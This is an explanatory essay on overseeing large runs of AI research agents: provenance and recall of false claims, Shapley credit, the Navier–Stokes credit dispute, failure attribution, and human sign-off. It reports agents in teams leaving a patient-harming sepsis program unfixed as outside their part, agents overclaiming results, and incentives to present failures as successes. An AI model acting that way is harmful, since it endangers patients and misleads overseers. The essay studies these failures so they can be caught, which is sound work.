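The generalised quantum Stein's lemma concerns how quickly the chance of mistaking an entangled quantum state for an unentangled one shrinks as an experimenter measures more copies. Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio posted a proof in 2009 and published it in 2010, and other physicists built on it. In 2022, a group that included Brandão and Plenio described a gap in one step of the proof.

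The group then had to work out which later results no longer had a proof. One was a well-known theorem about when physicists can convert entanglement from one form to another and back without loss. In 2024, new proofs showed that the lemma was true. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that checking a new proof in Lean exposed further small imprecisions.

When the justification for a claim fails, the claim and everything built on it may still be right. In this case, nobody could tell for two years whether they were. Deleting the lemma would have thrown away true results, and leaving it marked as proved would have misled people, so an overseer needs a way to record that a claim's status is unknown.

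### What happened in agent runs

The agents at Purdue had the same kind of problem. The program that checked their certified bounds, which are proved limits on how good a solution to an optimisation problem can be, turned out to be too lax. It didn't enforce some conditions on the range and curvature of the functions involved, and some steps that should have been exact were off by as much as 0.0000000002.

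The agents repaired the program, replayed every old certificate and withdrew their original claim. Only 188 of the 269 certificates passed, so one fault had undermined 30% of them, though every bound may still be true. A reviewer who replayed a random sample with the original program would have found nothing wrong. The agents could recall the certificates quickly because they had stored each one in a form a repaired program could replay.

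In the first laboratory of the 936-agent study, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier reports 32 such corrections in all, often within hours of the agent posting a headline result. Fast corrections are especially useful in a shared workspace because fewer agents have time to build on the mistake. The count doesn't show how many errors the agents missed.

The study's provenance ledger also worked well for its purpose. Agents who audited headline findings recomputed them from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. But a ledger can only help catch invented numbers, not wrong explanations of real ones. The agents who mistook an overloaded service's error messages for a "collapse" in a model's abilities had drawn their graph from real output files. The agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions, so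 an agent that reads only abstracts would often pick up a claim stronger than the evidence supports.

Those agents' citation chains were no deeper than chance would produce, which probably limited how far errors could spread. In other systems, agents build on each other's work much more deeply. When Shah and colleagues had agents reconstruct programs from their documentation, later agents built on 94.7% of all contributions, and the final solution depended, directly or indirectly, on 82 to 93% of everything in the repository. An overseer hopes to see this kind of reuse in a shared workspace, but it also gives an early mistake many ways to reach the final result.

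### Labels, links and limits

The simplest safeguard is a status label on every claim. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes giving each claim its own record, with a label such as supported, unsupported, contradicted or needs human review. The label should also include how the claim was checked, since having a fresh agent read it is a weaker check than having a program replay it. Agents should link to a claim instead of copying its text, because a copied sentence loses its label.

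Each claim needs a record of where it came from. Shah and colleagues require an agent to name the earlier contributions that informed its own before it can publish. The agents declare these links themselves, so some may be wrong or missing.

The links also have to be specific. *EA-Graph* (2026) reports that when a record names only the files behind each claim, a change to the files casts doubt on most claims, including many that never used the part that changed. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) examines provenance in networks of facts that agents build from documents. Records that backed one narrow claim were trustworthy, but records that backed a summary of several sentences were wrong about two thirds of the time, nearly always because they kept content that no longer followed from the evidence. Agents should therefore link each sentence of a summary to its evidence separately.

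Numbers are easier to link to their source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which studies misattributed numbers in agents' papers, notes that some agents use short commands to insert computed values into the text. If each command reads its value directly from a results file, correcting the file also corrects the number in the paper. The agent still has to check that the sentence around the number is still true.

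The third safeguard limits what agents may build on unchecked claims. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues for blocking such claims from later outputs altogether, because a check at the end comes too late to stop errors from accumulating. Guo and colleagues show such a block in Clarus, where an auditing agent gave one task a score of 0 because it lacked evidence of where some of its software had come from. The system then redesigned the experiment phase before any agent could start writing the paper. The project required considerable bookkeeping, with 589 logged events for 8 agents and 30 tasks, or about 20 events per task.

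Strictly barring agents from building on unchecked claims would leave many of them waiting for reviewers, who are usually the slowest part of a run. A milder rule would let agents explore an unchecked claim but label everything they build on it as provisional. The overseer could also forbid chains of more than two unchecked claims.

Reviewers can then start with the claims that support the most later work. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong, a check takes two hours and catches 70% of errors, and each result built on a false claim wastes ten hours. On average, checking a claim saves time if about 15 or more results will rest on it. A program can count those results and send the claim to a reviewer, preferably before the fifteenth agent has started.

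### Recalling what a false claim supported

When a claim falls, the overseer has to find everything that depended on it. A recall could go like this:

1. Mark the claim as withdrawn and give the reason, so that no agent starts new work from it.
2. Follow the links to every later claim that rests on it, directly or through other claims, and label those "under review".
3. Starting with the nearest, check whether each one has enough support without the withdrawn claim. If it doesn't, rerun or reprove it from corrected premises.
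4. Restore the claims that pass and withdraw the rest.
5. Rebuild any summaries that used the claim, and restart agents that still have it in their working memory.

The fifth step is easy to forget. *Keep Your Receipts* describes summaries that rest only on retracted papers but don't name them. A search for the papers' names misses these summaries, so agents keep retrieving them.

The third step requires knowing which combinations of evidence are enough to justify a claim. A claim that needs both an experiment and a robustness check is no longer justified if either fails, but one that needs only one of two experiments is still justified if the other fails. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) records these combinations as "support sets", each of which is enough to justify the claim on its own.

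They tested the idea on 815 revisions to artificial research records. A version that treated each piece of evidence as enough on its own found only 20.5% of the claims that had lost their support. Another method flagged everything downstream, which caught all of those claims but also flagged 30.3% of the sound claims that had other support. With support sets and a complete set of links, the system made neither mistake.

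Missing links quickly weakened this protection. When Kumar and colleagues deleted 5% of the true links, 17.2% of the statements that should have been withdrawn remained. False links weakened it too, because a false link can look like another source of support. With 10% false links, 23.4% remained. The records were artificial, so the rates in real research could be quite different.

The overseer should keep withdrawn claims and their old records, but hide them from ordinary searches. The reason for a withdrawal sometimes turns out to be wrong, and a later auditor may need to see which claims agents had accepted when they made a decision. The Purdue agents kept their withdrawn claims, so anyone can still see which certificates failed.

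### Two record systems and their speed

In Kumar and colleagues' Transactional Research Ledger, an agent proposes a change, and the system applies it to a private copy of the whole record. The system then updates every dependent claim, checks a set of consistency rules, and either saves the new version or cancels the change. Agents can't export a paper while any statement in it depends on withdrawn support.

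Revisions become slow as the record grows. One revision took about 2 seconds with 10,000 linked groups of three records, 9 to 18 seconds with 50,000, and 65 seconds with 100,000. Finding the affected claims took only 0.2 of those 65 seconds, and most of the rest was spent copying, checking and saving the entire record. If revisions have to wait for each other, the system can make about 55 an hour on the largest record, far too few for 1,000 agents that each make one an hour. Kumar and colleagues ran these tests on a laptop, and a simpler way of saving roughly halved the time. Saving only the changes should be much faster, but they haven't built a system that does this.

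*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) proposes a record that works more like a scientific literature. Nobody can alter a published item, so an agent corrects a mistake by publishing a new item that names the old one and explains why it was replaced. Every argument must state its evidence, assumptions and purpose. Agents can cite something as evidence only if its publisher declared it to be evidence, and messages between agents never qualify. That rule would stop agents from using a casual chat-room remark as a premise.

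Symposium's software checks that each item has the right form, but nothing tests its quality, so agents can publish without waiting for a reviewer or for updates to other claims. They have to write a reason for each piece of evidence, which uses tokens. Recalling an item takes more work, because a correction doesn't change the status of anything that cited the old item, and each item lists only the earlier items it cites. Someone has to search for the withdrawn item's name, then for the names of the items that cited it, and so on. Pratt gives no timings, so it is unclear how long this would take in a large run.

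An overseer could publish everything in an unalterable record and keep a dependency ledger only for claims that other agents use. The ledger would then stay small enough to update quickly.

Both systems depend on complete links. To test for missing ones, the overseer can pick an accepted claim at random, have a fresh agent search later work for every use of it, and compare that list with the recorded links. If the agent finds 40 uses and the record contains 38 of them, 5% of the links are missing. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, with that share missing, recalls missed about one bad statement in six.

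## Assigning credit and responsibility

The links that let an overseer recall a false claim also show which agents contributed to a true one. An overseer wants to know which models, prompts and agents to use again after a successful run, and has to find and repair the cause after a failure. People outside the run also need to know who will take responsibility if a result turns out to be wrong or harmful.

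One measure can't serve all of these purposes. An agent can make the decisive discovery and still be easy to replace, and a person may have to answer for an error that only an agent could have prevented.

### Dividing credit when contributions overlap

The obvious way to measure an agent's contribution is to ask what would have happened without it, but this can give too little credit to agents who could have replaced each other. Suppose agent A has an idea that either B or C could turn into a proof, and all three take part in a successful run. There would be no proof without A, so A gets full credit. B and C get none, because either could have finished the proof without the other, even though the run would have failed if both had been absent.

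In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that avoids this. For each order in which the agents could join the run one at a time, the credit goes to the agent whose arrival first makes success possible. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Agent that makes success possible |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
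| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. In general, if v(S) is the value that a set S of agents would produce by themselves, and there are N agents, the share of agent i is

Σ [s!(N − s − 1)!/N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out agent i, and s is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the agents in S arrive before i, and the second bracket is what i adds to them.

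B and C are perfect substitutes in this example only because each is certain to succeed. A backup deserves more credit when the agent it backs up is unreliable. Suppose B and C each have an independent 60% chance of finishing A's idea. At least one of them succeeds 84% of the time, so removing B lowers the chance of success from 84% to 60%. The Shapley values are 0.48 for A and 0.18 each for B and C, or about 57%, 21% and 21% of the total.

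### What happens to copies

An overseer can start as many copies of B as the budget allows. If n identical agents could each finish the proof for certain, A gets n/(n + 1) of the credit and each of those agents gets 1/(n(n + 1)).

| Finishers | A's share | Each finisher's share | All finishers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

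The finisher that wrote the proof does the same work in every row. Its share falls because the overseer could have replaced it, so a tiny Shapley value is not evidence of bad work. The small values in the last row don't justify deleting all 1,000 finishers, because none would be left to turn A's idea into a proof.

The calculation also quickly becomes impossible as the number of agents grows. Three agents form 8 possible sets, counting the empty one, 30 form about a billion, and 1,000 form about 10^301. To value a set, someone has to know what those agents would have achieved without the rest, which usually means running them again. Statisticians can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join. With 10,000 agents, an overseer who repeatedly halves the list needs about 14 tests per order to find the agent that makes success possible. A sample of 1,000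 orders would then need about 14,000 reruns, and a single run of the Navier–Stokes search cost OpenAI millions of dollars.

An overseer can instead treat each group of agents as a single contributor. Five groups have only 31 possible combinations, and the overseer has already run one of them. But the credit depends on how the overseer groups the agents. If B and C form one group in the original example, A's share drops from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the work is the same.

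### Crediting what an overseer can use again

For most runs, it is simpler to credit the model, prompt, tools and starting papers of the agent that found the proof. Crediting these settings is useful because the overseer can use them again, while the agent itself may no longer exist once the run ends.

The single best result is very weak evidence of which prompt is better. If an overseer gives ten equally good prompts to 1,000 agents each, one of the ten will still produce the best result. A fair comparison uses many tasks or repeated attempts. Suppose 200 agents with one prompt succeed 12% of the time and 200 with another succeed 6% of the time. The 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so even 400 attempts are barely enough to show that the first prompt is better.

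Some systems keep agents running and reward them. Asaria and colleagues use agents as principal investigators, each leading a group of other agents. Each investigator has a lasting identity and a record of its proposals and results, and competes for grants of computing time. Three judging agents score each proposal separately for method, value and boldness. An investigator can also decline to apply and explain why the work isn't worth doing, and the system keeps that argument on record.

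Reputation in this system comes from successful projects, and the designers can choose whether the judges see it. If the judges see it, early luck can grow into a lasting advantage. Suppose two equally good laboratories start with one success each, every funded project succeeds, and each new grant goes to a laboratory with a probability equal to its share of past successes. In the long run, either laboratory's share of the grants is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is an even chance that one of them ends up with more than three quarters.

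Asaria and colleagues plan to limit this by holding a lottery among proposals close to the funding cutoff. They also have to decide whether a well-run experiment with a negative result counts as a success. If it doesn't, an agent competing for funding has a reason to avoid risky questions or describe its failures as successes.

### How people have shared credit

Contests have the simplest rule, which is that the sponsor pays whoever wins. In the Netflix Prize, two teams had the same final test score to four decimal places. The team that submitted 20 minutes earlier received the million dollars, and the other received nothing. Shapley's rule would have split the money equally, since either entry would have given Netflix what it wanted. Paying one winner is easy to administer and gives everyone a reason to hurry, but the prize is a poor record of who contributed.

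A sponsor or team can also pay people who helped the winner. In 2009 the American defence research agency DARPA offered $40,000 to the first team to locate ten red balloons placed around the United States. A team from MIT promised $2,000 to the person who found each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had recruited the finder, $500 to whoever had recruited that person, and so on. The team found all ten in under nine hours. People can cheat such a scheme by inventing links. For example, someone who finds a balloon can recruit a second account of their own, report the balloon from it and collect two payments. Agents that earn credit whenever others cite them could likewise cite each other for no good reason.

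Physics collaborations mostly don't use author lists to measure individual contributions. A new member of ATLAS qualifies as an author by spending part of their time for about a year on work the experiment needs, such as calibrating the detector or maintaining software. Their name then appears, in alphabetical order, on nearly every paper, including those about analyses they took no part in. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors, whose names and institutions filled 24 of the paper's 33 pages.

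This rule rewards people who build and run the detector, without whom there would be no data. But readers can learn almost nothing from such a list about what each person did. For *What Does It Mean to Be an Author?* (2006), Jeremy Birnholtz interviewed physicists at CERN and found that, although the formal record gave them all the same credit, they judged each other by other signs, such as conference talks, letters of recommendation and what colleagues said about them.

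Polymath published under a single pseudonym. This worked because readers could look up the original blog comments, which were dated and carried the participants' names. The pseudonym avoided an argument over whether someone who had posted three useful comments should count as an author, but it made it hard for young mathematicians to list the result among their publications.

Many journals now ask for contributor-role statements as well as author lists. The most common system, CRediT, has 14 roles, including conceiving the study, writing software, checking results and raising money. These statements are more informative than an alphabetical author list, but authors write their own, and they don't show how much work each person did. Pratt's record system for agents makes a related distinction. It records each item's publisher separately from its author, because an agent may post an article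 that somebody else wrote, and the publisher is responsible for what it declares to be evidence.

The provenance record of a parallel run already shows which agent produced each claim, so an overseer has little use for an author list of 10,000 agents. People's contributions are harder to describe, and a useful statement of them would list who chose the problem, who wrote the prompts, who moved agents between approaches and which claims each person read.

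Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that anyone can enforce a rule about how much of the work a person must do. Someone can always rewrite an agent's output, and a theorem has no fixed wording to watermark. They cite one experiment in which only about a fifth of people who had written with a model mentioned it, and thirteen others in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. They conclude that institutions should stop penalising disclosure, stop counting papers, and judge a result by whether it is correct, new and useful. That would remove one reason to hide how a result came about, but it would not settle who had the idea, which still matters to people who spend years developing one.

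### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof led to an argument about credit. The proof's approach goes back to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. As Quanta Magazine explains, they built a sequence of fluid flows, none of which breaks down, and combined them into one that does. By 2023 they had used this to show that the Euler equations can develop a singularity when a rough external force acts on the fluid. The Millennium problem requires a smooth force, and their combined force was not smooth.

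Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, spent about a year extending this work as a personal collaboration, with help from Claude and Codex. In mid-August 2026 they obtained singularities with smooth forces for the Euler equations and a related system. They posted the proofs on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result the next day.

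Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work, and whether their private material in Codex could have contributed. Axios reports that he also accused Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, of pushing to remove Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge works for Anthropic. According to Forkast, Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

OpenAI accepts that the rumour that prompted its run concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, though it says it realised this only later. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. By its account, it contacted them on 6 September, after checking its own proof, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It offered to show them its prompts and to make a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly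 and that its Euler result needs no external force. OpenAI credits the pair with the first proof for the forced Euler equations and does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

In its first statement on the Codex sessions, OpenAI said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, but they do not try to decide who is right.

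A similar method would not prove that OpenAI's agents had seen private drafts. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and OpenAI's paper cites their work. The agents could read a cached copy of the internet, so they could have started from the same publications as Buckmaster and Alpöge. A provenance record can show what the agents read much better than what their model had learned in training, because a log of every document they opened would not cover the training.

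The rumour matters even if it contained no mathematics, because hearing that somebody has solved a famous problem is a reason to start working on it now. Hearing which version they solved would be a much larger hint. But if OpenAI's agents tried every version, as the company says, the rumour affected the timing and the choice of problems more than the method.

There is much less disagreement about Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Their position resembles agent A's, because two teams were trying to finish what they had begun. If each team would certainly have finished without the other, Shapley's rule would give Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa together 2/3 of the credit. Terence Tao, quoted by Forkast, saw no fundamental obstacle to extending Buckmaster and Alpöge's approach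 to the full Navier–Stokes equations. But nobody knows whether Buckmaster and Alpöge would have succeeded, and getting from a rough force to a smooth one may have been harder than "finishing" suggests.

The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had apparently been settled. It will assign credit under its own rules, through a process it calls deliberately unhurried. An overseer can make such a process easier by recording, before the run starts, what the people involved have heard about other groups' work, from whom and when. The overseer can also withhold any tips from a few agents. If those agents find the same approach as the others, the tip was probably not essential.

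### Finding the step that caused a failure

Assigning credit for human research is difficult partly because nobody can rerun years of work with one person missing. An overseer can rerun AI agents, so finding the cause of a failure is more practical.

The first benchmark for identifying which agent caused a team's failure was Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes it as 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from automatically designed teams and 58 from a team that people designed. Human experts discussed each log until they agreed which agent had made the decisive error and at which step. Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having a model find that error. The model either read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half of the log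 contained the error. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2%.

Those figures are now out of date. The failed runs came from agents using GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), and the models used to judge them were about as old. Later researchers have also changed what counts as a right answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports exact matches but also gives credit for naming a step close to the decisive one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records several experts' views of each failure, because experts can reasonably disagree about the cause.

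Who&When Pro, a much larger set described in *ReCast* (2026), does not rely on experts' opinions. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the ones that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause from 15 agent systems. The method resembles planting errors to test reviewers and has a similar limitation, because each failure has one inserted cause, whereas a real run may have several errors.

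To find the cause of a real failure, an overseer can replay the run with one step changed:

1. Restore the files, messages and working memory as they were just before the suspected step.
2. Replace that step with a corrected version.
3. Let the agents continue from there, without forcing them to repeat their later actions.
4. Do this several times, and count how often the run succeeds.
5. Replay it equally often from the same point without the correction.

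The last step is necessary because agents don't behave the same way every time, so a failed run may succeed on a second attempt by luck. Suppose 7 of 10 corrected replays succeed, compared with 2 of 10 uncorrected ones. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 38 points. With 50 replays of each kind and the same success rates, the margin would be about 17 points.

The corrected version also has to be fair, because nearly any step will look decisive if the overseer replaces a weak plan with the complete solution.

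### When a failure has several causes

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive step as one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The visible symptom may appear much later. When several steps meet this definition, the benchmark's rule is to blame the earliest.

That rule makes scoring simple, but it may not show an overseer what to repair. Suppose one agent makes a mistake in a formula and a reviewing agent misses it. Correcting either step would have saved the run, but the rule assigns the blame to the agent that wrote the formula. If such mistakes are rare and varied, and the reviewer misses a third of them, improving the reviewer will prevent more failures than improving the agent that wrote the formula.

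The opposite case, in which either of two mistakes is enough to ruin the result, is harder to detect. If one agent uses the wrong units and another accidentally deletes half the data, the run still fails when only one mistake is corrected, so a test that corrects one step at a time finds no cause.

| | Correct the first error | Correct the second error | Correct both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run fails only if both errors occur | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
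| Either error is enough to make the run fail | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

Shapley's rule divides the blame equally in both rows because the two errors in each row have the same effect. Changing one step at a time would assign full blame to each error in the first row and none to either in the second.

It is better for an overseer to follow the provenance links back from the wrong claim and test only the steps it depended on than to test every pair of steps. A run of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs, so ten replays of each would take 49,500 replays, compared with 1,000 for single steps. If no single correction works, the overseer can correct all the suspicious steps together and then put each error back on its own. Any error that makes the run fail again is a sufficient cause.

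Replaying is also limited when every agent does its own task properly but nobody tests whether the finished parts work together. There is then no wrong step to correct, because the failure comes from the missing test.

### When every agent leaves the problem to another

Psychologists have studied this kind of omission in people since the 1960s. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then played a recording of what sounded like one of the participants having a seizure. Of the students who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

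A larger group can make up for some of the loss. If five bystanders each had an independent 31% chance of getting help, at least one would do so about 84% of the time, nearly as often as a single bystander would. But copies of one model tend to make the same decision in the same situation. If all five always acted alike, the chance that any of them got help would stay at 31%.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same effect in agents. In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27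 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so no program could meet both goals. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

One study compared programs for detecting sepsis written by a single agent with those written by a team of nine, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts and assigned each to a different agent. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, or roughly 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Neither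 a test of one agent nor a test of the team on another task can therefore predict how a team of that agent's copies will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the team of agents did each of these less often than the single agent. Some agents saw the problem but left it alone because it was outside their part of the work. Leaving it alone can be sensible, since an agent that rewrites others' work whenever it disagrees could also do damage.

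The researchers then tried several changes to the team. This table shows the average gain from each change over the ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. It also shows how much of that gain remains after a statistical adjustment for whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after adjustment |
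|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, whom the manager made responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The lead seems to have helped mainly by testing and repairing the program. The document hardly changed how often agents did this, so it probably made each agent more cautious in its own part. Its effect was modest and varied between models. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task.

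Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not close it either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The group chat helped with some models, but its average gain could be due to chance.

The evidence that safety leads help is stronger than the evidence that testing and repair explain the gap. The researchers assigned the safety leads, so they can be fairly confident that the leads made a difference. They did not control which teams tested their programs, and teams that tested may have differed in other ways. On the news task, testing and repair explained the gap consistently for only one model. In ten further tasks on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead made teams of Claude Opus 4.1 score better on ethics than a single agent. All of the experiments used Claude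 models, and the single agent is a convenient standard whose answers are not necessarily correct.

For a research run, the equivalent of a safety lead would be one agent responsible for whether the final result is sound as a whole. It should run the analysis from start to finish and have permission to change any part. It also needs its own budget, because an agent that has to finish another task first may never test the whole result.

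### What a signature can guarantee

A lead agent can find and repair errors, but it can't pay compensation or lose a job. Journals therefore require a human author who takes responsibility for the work, and in medicine and engineering somebody is legally responsible when a result harms people.

Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that this need is real but doubt that a human signature meets it. They argue that if the signer can't check the claim, the institution gets "a signature rather than a safeguard". Someone with one working week to approve all 53 papers and laboratory programmes from their own run would have about 45 minutes for each, far too little for a careful check.

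A signature can still do some good when the signer hasn't read the work. It gives an injured person somebody to complain to. It also gives the signer a reason to insist on better checks beforehand, or to refuse to sign. But this works only if the signer has the power to delay the result and the expertise to know which checks to demand. Otherwise the signer takes the blame for an error they had no real chance of preventing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Careful people may decline the job, which leaves it to people who sign with little scrutiny.

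One reply is that an institution can answer for its process even if no person has read every result. Large physics collaborations already work this way. An ATLAS paper has 3,000 authors, and none of them has checked all of it, but the collaboration can say who reviewed each part and what the reviewers asked. Similarly, American law has since 2002 required the chief executive and finance chief of a public company to certify its financial reports. They can't check every transaction, but they must also certify that the company has controls to catch errors and that they have evaluated those controls. They can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false report.

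A laboratory could sign a similar statement about a parallel run. It might say that auditors checked 300 of 9,000 claims at random and found no serious errors, that they caught 27 of 30 planted errors, and that a person read all 40 claims that other work depends on. The random sample would put the rate of serious errors below about 1.1%, assuming the auditors miss a tenth of them, as they did with the planted errors.

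Outsiders can test a statement like that, but not a bare signature. If a laboratory promises an error rate of no more than 2%, and an independent group finds 8 serious errors in a random sample of 100 claims, the promise is almost certainly false. A laboratory with a 2% error rate would get a result that bad only about once in a thousand samples. The outsiders need access to the claims and the provenance record, so if a laboratory keeps both private, people still have to trust its signature.

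The weakness of this reply is that an institution can divide responsibility among so many people that nobody acts on it. The audit team may assume that the model's developers have tested for a problem, while the developers assume that the audit will catch it. Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest naming one person for each duty instead of making everybody responsible for everything, though their experiment tested agents and is only indirect evidence about people. One person could be responsible for the random audit, another for checking that the formal statements match the published claims, and a third for withdrawing results when a premise fails. Each would sign only for what they can check, and would need the authority to stop publication.

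When an error could cause harm that compensation can't undo, someone who understands the claim should still read it and sign for the claim itself. An average error rate of 1% doesn't help the patient who receives the one wrong dose in a hundred. If nobody understands the claim well enough to sign for it, the institution should hold back any use that could hurt people until somebody does, even if it publishes the result for others to study.
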